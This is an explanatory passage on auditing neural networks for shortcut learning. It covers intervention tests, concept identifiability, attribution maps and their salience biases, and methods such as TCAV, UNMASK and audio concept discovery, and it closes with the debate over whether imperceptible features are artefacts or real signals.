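Random checks can sometimes reveal that all the known candidates are wrong, because they can include interventions on which the candidates agree. Twenty random checks exposed 69 per cent of the false certificates at the higher limit. If the candidates are all wrong about a fraction ρ of interventions, catching this with probability 1 − β takes about ln(1/β)/ρ random checks. If they are wrong about 5 per cent of interventions, a 95 per cent chance of catching it takes about 60 checks. A tester can therefore use many fewer checks by choosing ones that eliminate known candidates, but should also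 include some that don't depend on the list of candidates.

The method also becomes harder to apply as systems grow. Finding the intervention that separates the candidates with the least effort can take exponentially long in the worst case. The digit networks had one known unit per digit, but most networks spread a feature over many units, so a tester would first have to find which ones to change.

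### Edits that change more than one thing

An edit separates two candidates only if it leaves every other relevant feature unchanged. Suppose a tester turns a red square into a red circle of the same width. The circle covers only 79 per cent as much of the picture, so a network that counts red pixels may change its answer without responding to shape. Making the areas equal would make the circle 13 per cent wider than the square. No edit can turn a square into a circle while preserving both width and area, so the tester also needs squares and circles of several sizes to rule out both as explanations.

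Swapping one part of an image can have side effects. In the digit experiments, swapping a 3 for an 8 also changed the handwriting, so in the simpler version Khanzadeh and colleagues repeated each swap with five different digits and took the majority answer. This reduces the influence of any one person's handwriting, but it wouldn't remove a side effect that all five swaps share. Natural pictures have more of these side effects. Pasting a bird from one photograph into another can leave a visible edge, and the lighting may no longer match.

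### When the inputs are identical

Some concepts can't be separated by any choice of inputs. In *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, Achille and Soatto (2022) call the set of all data that a concept ω could produce its *efflux*, *I*(ω). Two concepts ω and ω′ are *indistinguishable* if *I*(ω) = *I*(ω′). A concept is *identifiable* within a class if no other concept in the class has the same efflux.

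The efflux is usually far larger than any training set. Achille and Soatto give the example of a few pictures labelled "kitchen", which might equally illustrate "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff". These concepts are still identifiable, because there are possible pictures of outdoor kitchens and of white things that aren't kitchens. The training set doesn't single out "square" among the square detector's four rules, but "square" is still identifiable because a blue square is a possible picture.

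If every possible photograph of one of the twins Judy and Trudy is also a possible photograph of the other, the twins have the same efflux and are not identifiable from photographs. Examining the network's internal activations wouldn't help, because those depend only on the input. Adding fingerprints would give the twins different effluxes, so whether a concept is identifiable depends on the sensors as well as on the rival concepts.

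Identifiability guarantees only that, for each rival, some possible input separates it from the target. If Judy differs from her lookalike Trudy only by a freckle on her left cheek, a photograph from the right can't tell them apart. Achille and Soatto therefore distinguish a passive observer, who takes whatever data arrive, from an active one, who can ask Judy to turn her head. They argue that a passive observer will always be a step behind a forger who produces convincing fakes, whereas an active one can in principle settle on the right identity after finitely many observations. But an outsider generally can't know when the observer has settled on the right identity, because a later observation might still expose a mistake, so the testing has to continue.

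## Finding a lookalike that nobody has named

Tests for known lookalikes don't help when nobody has thought of the one the network learned. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the scans. She can't measure worst-group accuracy without knowing which groups to compare, and she has no reason to edit out the tag, so she needs a method that suggests what the network might be relying on.

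### Where suspects come from

An *attribution map* scores each part of an input by how much it influenced the output. The simplest kind uses gradients. If *f*(*x*) is the network's score for "arthritis" and *x*_*i* is the brightness of pixel *i*, the pixel's importance is |∂*f*/∂*x*_*i*|, which measures how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. This can miss pixels that matter a great deal, because a network that is already confident may barely react to small changes. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image *x*′ to the real one:

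importance of pixel *i* = (*x*_*i* − *x*′_*i*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*_*i* d*t*.

These values sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), so the map divides the whole change in score among the pixels. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) instead works backwards from the output, sharing each unit's relevance among the units below it according to how much each contributed.

A map shows where the important pixels are but not what matters about them, so it can't separate a square's colour from its shape.

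Methods that use concept directions can distinguish the intended concept from a lookalike. TCAV, the best-known of these, finds the direction in the network's activations that separates examples of a concept from other examples. It then calculates the share of inputs in a class for which a small step in that direction raises the class's score. The auditor has to choose the concept and collect the examples, so she can test only concepts she has already thought of.

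The training set is a third place to look for candidate lookalikes. *Influence functions* estimate how the network's error on one test input would change if a given training example counted for slightly more or less, without retraining the network for each one. If the most influential examples for a misdiagnosed knee all contain a hospital tag, the engineer may notice the tag. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines influence rankings with attribution maps. In one experiment, the researchers put a patch on a varying share of the training pictures of dogs, then added it to test pictures of ships. The more common the patch had been in training, the more the maps concentrated on it.

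An auditor can also group a network's mistakes by similarity and look for what each group shares. If a bird classifier uses only the background, all its mistakes are on birds with the wrong background, and the auditor would probably see the pattern. But if the data are fully confounded, the held-out pictures contain no such birds, so the network makes no such mistakes on them.

Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, groups attribution maps instead, so it can also use pictures that the network classified correctly. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in 2019, when they reported a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort pictures into groups for their correction methods. It worked poorly on complex features and very small groups. This is a serious weakness because an auditor most needs to find the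 rare mismatched pictures.

### A test with planted signals

To test whether such methods work, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks with known shortcuts. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of a training set of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They then added the signal to images that the network had placed in other classes, and measured how often its answer switched to the planted class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if its answer switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal.

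The table shows the visual similarity between attribution maps for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. Two random images score close to 0 and identical images score 1. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 count as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. SmoothGrad is an attribution method that averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input, while guided backpropagation passes only positive signals back through the network.

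| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged scans: map from a network that relies on the tag, against the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged scans: map from a normal network, against the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged scans: maps from the two networks, against each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

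The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network didn't. An auditor who saw a highlighted tag could easily conclude that a normal network was relying on it.

The bottom row covers an auditor who has only untagged scans. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. The maps from the two networks differed, since three of the four scores show only weak similarity. But a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, and an auditor usually has no normal network for comparison. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers looked for it.

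TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms, but it failed on the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, its rankings for the two networks were statistically indistinguishable. Influence ranking put more training examples containing the signal near the top for all three signals, but only if the auditor happened to start from a test input that also contained it.

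The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. People who had no warning about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject a faulty classifier. Their median rating was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with the predictions alone. Among people who knew what to look for, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

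*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposed a way to score every type of explanation on this task. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success, because an explanation can contain information about a shortcut even if a person can't find it there.

### Salience or information

The false alarms suggest that a tag may stand out on a map simply because it stands out in the picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They made three training sets:

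- In the confounded set, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced set, half of each had it.
- In the plain set, none had it.

The networks trained on confounded pictures learned a shortcut. Their AUROC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on confounded pictures but 0.79 on balanced ones. The networks trained on balanced pictures scored about 0.89 on both.

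The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP. They divided the average importance of pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole picture. If attribution maps reflect what a network has learned, this ratio should be much higher for the confounded networks. But it was about 2 when the test picture had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't, whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced pictures. The watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, and the training set explained at most 3 per cent.

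A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, produced similar maps. Reversing the colour code so that high numbers stood for dark pixels did not change the pictures, but three of the methods tended to give the watermark less importance than before.

A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. Regardless of how the network had been trained, four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones. The exception was deconvolution, an older method.

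These results seriously weaken maps as evidence of a shortcut, but they don't mean that every highlighted watermark is a mistake. The networks trained on plain pictures scored 0.90 on plain pictures and 0.85 on confounded ones, so the watermark probably affected their answers even though they never learned to associate it with dogs. A balanced network may also use the watermark to work out what lies underneath it, which is harmless. In these cases, a map that highlights the watermark may correctly show that it influenced the output but mislead an auditor about why. Clark and colleagues tested only one standard type of convolutional network and used each method's default settings.

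Comparing an explanation with the network's usual explanations may reveal an unnamed lookalike. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) does this for networks that receive both an image and a text, by measuring how much each contributes to an answer and flagging unusual proportions. A planted mark in pictures of digits raised the image's average share from 39.6 to 74.9 per cent. The method flagged every case with a planted image shortcut and 73.8 per cent of those with a text shortcut, without false alarms. However, the test groups had at most 15 inputs each. If nearly every input contained the shortcut, relying on it would be the network's usual behaviour, so the method would not flag it.

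### Confirming a suspect in text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use language models to propose shortcuts and then test whether a classifier depends on them. One of their tasks is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The system works as follows:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the second sentence contains "never".
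2. The system runs the code on a sample of the training set and keeps patterns that go with a label in one part of the sample and again in another.
3. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but the label is different. If the classifier gives the associated label there unusually often, the pattern stays on the list.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. A different model checks the rewriting, and the code confirms that the pattern has gone.
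5. The system measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. It confirms the pattern if the fall is large enough and statistically significant.

The system found ten patterns for this task, including negation and words shared between the two sentences. It confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two older language models. One pattern multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by about ten in the training data, yet neither model relied on it. A strong correlation in the data therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned a shortcut.

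To check for false alarms, Ravuru and Srivastava used film reviews, where words like "wonderful" correlate with the label because they express what the task measures. The system correctly confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. This doesn't mean that the classifier ignored such words, because the edits had to preserve each review's sentiment and so presumably replaced one positive expression with another.

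The confirmed patterns can also replace hand-made group labels when refitting a network's last layer. This raised BERT's worst-group accuracy when classifying toxic comments from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, slightly above the 70.1 per cent that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with hand-labelled groups. Without access to those labels, the system found patterns for six of the eight social groups in the data, but missed "male" and "female".

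UNMASK can find only shortcuts that fit in a line of code, which excludes shortcuts such as topic and style. Its edits also sometimes remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect may overstate the effect of any one pattern. In a check of 100 edits, 94 left the correct answer unchanged.

### Naming a suspect in sound

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, start from explanations of the network's output instead of the training data. They divide a recording into tenth-of-a-second pieces, silence different ones, and observe how the classifier's output changes. They keep the 10% of the recording that most affects the output and ask six audio-language models to describe it. Another language model then summarises the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five concepts. They keep a concept if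 at least three of the six audio-language models support it.

The researchers planted five correlations by choosing training clips in which the target sound occurred with a second sound. They judged that a classifier had learned the shortcut if it did significantly worse on clips without the second sound. Each score below is the average of the accuracy on target clips and the accuracy on all other clips.

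| Target and planted sound | Score with planted sound | Score without it | Relevant concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "continuous sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | none |

The system clearly named the shortcut in three of the four classifiers that had learned it. Its label for the fourth, "continuous sound", would at least prompt an auditor to listen to the clips. Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms for the dog classifier or for five others trained without the planted sounds.

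That count covers only the planted sounds. For applause, one of the clean classifiers also produced "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Crowd noise did accompany much of the applause, but "explosion" misdescribed the applause itself. An auditor who didn't know what the researchers had planted would have to investigate all three.

The system silences short stretches of sound to find the important ones, but it doesn't test a suspected confounder by removing only that sound, such as taking the laughter out of a clip and leaving the applause. To check whether a classifier relies on the confounder, it compares different recordings, which may differ in difficulty. A bird classifier trained without wind scored 0.85 on birds with wind and 0.76 on birds without it, so the windy clips seem to have been easier. This difference could account for nearly half of the 0.18 drop in the table.

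### Locating several shortcuts in pictures

A network may use different shortcuts in different pictures, and a map averaged across pictures can hide this. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares three networks. The first is the network being audited, for example a hair-colour classifier trained on data where hair colour correlated with gender. The second was trained to predict gender, and the third, a reference network, was trained to predict hair colour from roughly balanced data.

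For each picture, the method divides the three attribution maps into a grid and ranks the cells by importance. It then removes from the first two rankings whatever the reference network's ranking can predict, and correlates what is left:

shortcut score = corr(audited | reference, gender | reference).

A high score means that the audited network and the gender network emphasise the same places, and that hair colour doesn't explain the overlap. Each cell's contribution to this correlation shows where they overlap. A matching calculation finds the places that the audited network shares with the reference network, and the method then sorts pictures with similar patterns into eight overlapping groups. An earlier version, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), combined all the pictures into a single result.

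This design partly addresses the salience problem, since a bright edge that stands out equally in all three maps should largely cancel out. But someone has to suspect gender first and train a network to predict it. The method can therefore locate only a shortcut that someone already suspects, although the location may suggest a more specific cause. In chest X-rays, where the suspected shortcut was the patient's sex, the shortcut areas were often around the breast shadow or below the lungs.

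Achara and colleagues ask whether the groups help an auditor find mistakes, but they give no hit rate or false-alarm rate for detecting shortcuts. In one group of faces, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical pictures, most of which showed blond men. Across five datasets, the 20% of pictures that the method rated riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors.

They also found that covering the areas that mattered for the real task usually lowered accuracy more than covering random areas. Covering the shortcut areas had weaker effects and didn't consistently narrow the gap between the best and worst groups. Weakening the shortcut areas inside the network while amplifying the task areas generally narrowed the gap. These results support using the maps to guide correction, but they confirm individual shortcuts much less directly than the edits in UNMASK do.

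### Artefact or real mark

An auditor who finds a pattern and confirms that the network relies on it still has to decide whether the pattern is a shortcut or a legitimate sign of the target. Clark and colleagues point out that attribution can't show which it is, because a network can use any stable correlation, whatever its cause. For example, a gene might produce both a disease and an unusual feature in brain scans. The feature would neither cause the disease nor result from it, but it could still be a good basis for diagnosis.

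The decision is hardest when people can't see the pattern at all, as with adversarial examples, where faint noise changes a network's answer. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs to fool one network, labelled them with that network's wrong answers, and trained a second network only on these images. The second network classified ordinary photographs correctly, so the faint patterns must have carried real information about the classes, even though they look meaningless to people.

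Critics replied that the information had leaked from the first network, which had learned from correct labels and supplied the new ones. Ilyas and colleagues answered that only the faint patterns could have carried that information, since everything a person could see in the pictures contradicted the new labels.

Buckner argues that a useful pattern may be an *artefact*, a regular product of the way an instrument interacts with the world, rather than a property of the thing in the picture. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. A naive listener might conclude that the horn has changed, but someone who understands the Doppler effect can use the drop to estimate the train's speed. On this view, people should neither discard nor trust a network's invisible features until they know where those features come from. Checking whether very different networks find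 the same feature would help, though they might all share the same artefact.

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, is more sceptical about adversarial examples. People can sometimes guess which wrong label a network will give, which suggests that networks and people see some of the same resemblances. Boge thinks these cases are unusually favourable to that view. Changing a few random pixels can also make a network misclassify an image, and heavy simulated snow doesn't always cause more errors than light snow, though it hides more of the object. He concludes that networks often respond to arrangements of pixels that merely correlate with objects.

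Yet Boge also thinks that a network may be right for reasons nobody understands. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from his questioner. In the *Actually Smart Hans problem*, by contrast, a network succeeds by using features that occur throughout the data and are very useful for prediction, but that people find hard or impossible to recognise. Researchers then lack the concepts to explain the network's correct predictions.

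His examples come from physics. When researchers removed the information about a hypothetical particle's mass from simulated collisions, a network did no better than guessing in one of their models, although nobody had told it to calculate mass. Another network learned to predict the motion of a pendulum, and two of its internal units tracked the strength of the restoring force and the damping rate. The researchers could recognise these quantities because physicists had already named them, and they knew what to plot the units against. Units that tracked an unfamiliar quantity might have looked like noise.

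An auditor can't judge a feature only by whether she can interpret it or whether it predicts well. The first test would reject discoveries of this kind, and the second would accept the hospital tag. Suppose a network that recognises jadeite relies on a faint pattern in the photographs that no human sorter can see. The pattern might come from the way jadeite's crystals scatter light, or from the camera at the mine that supplied most of the jadeite. Editing the pattern out of the photographs would change the network's answers in either case, so it wouldn't show which explanation is right. To find out, someone would have to photograph the same stones with a different camera.
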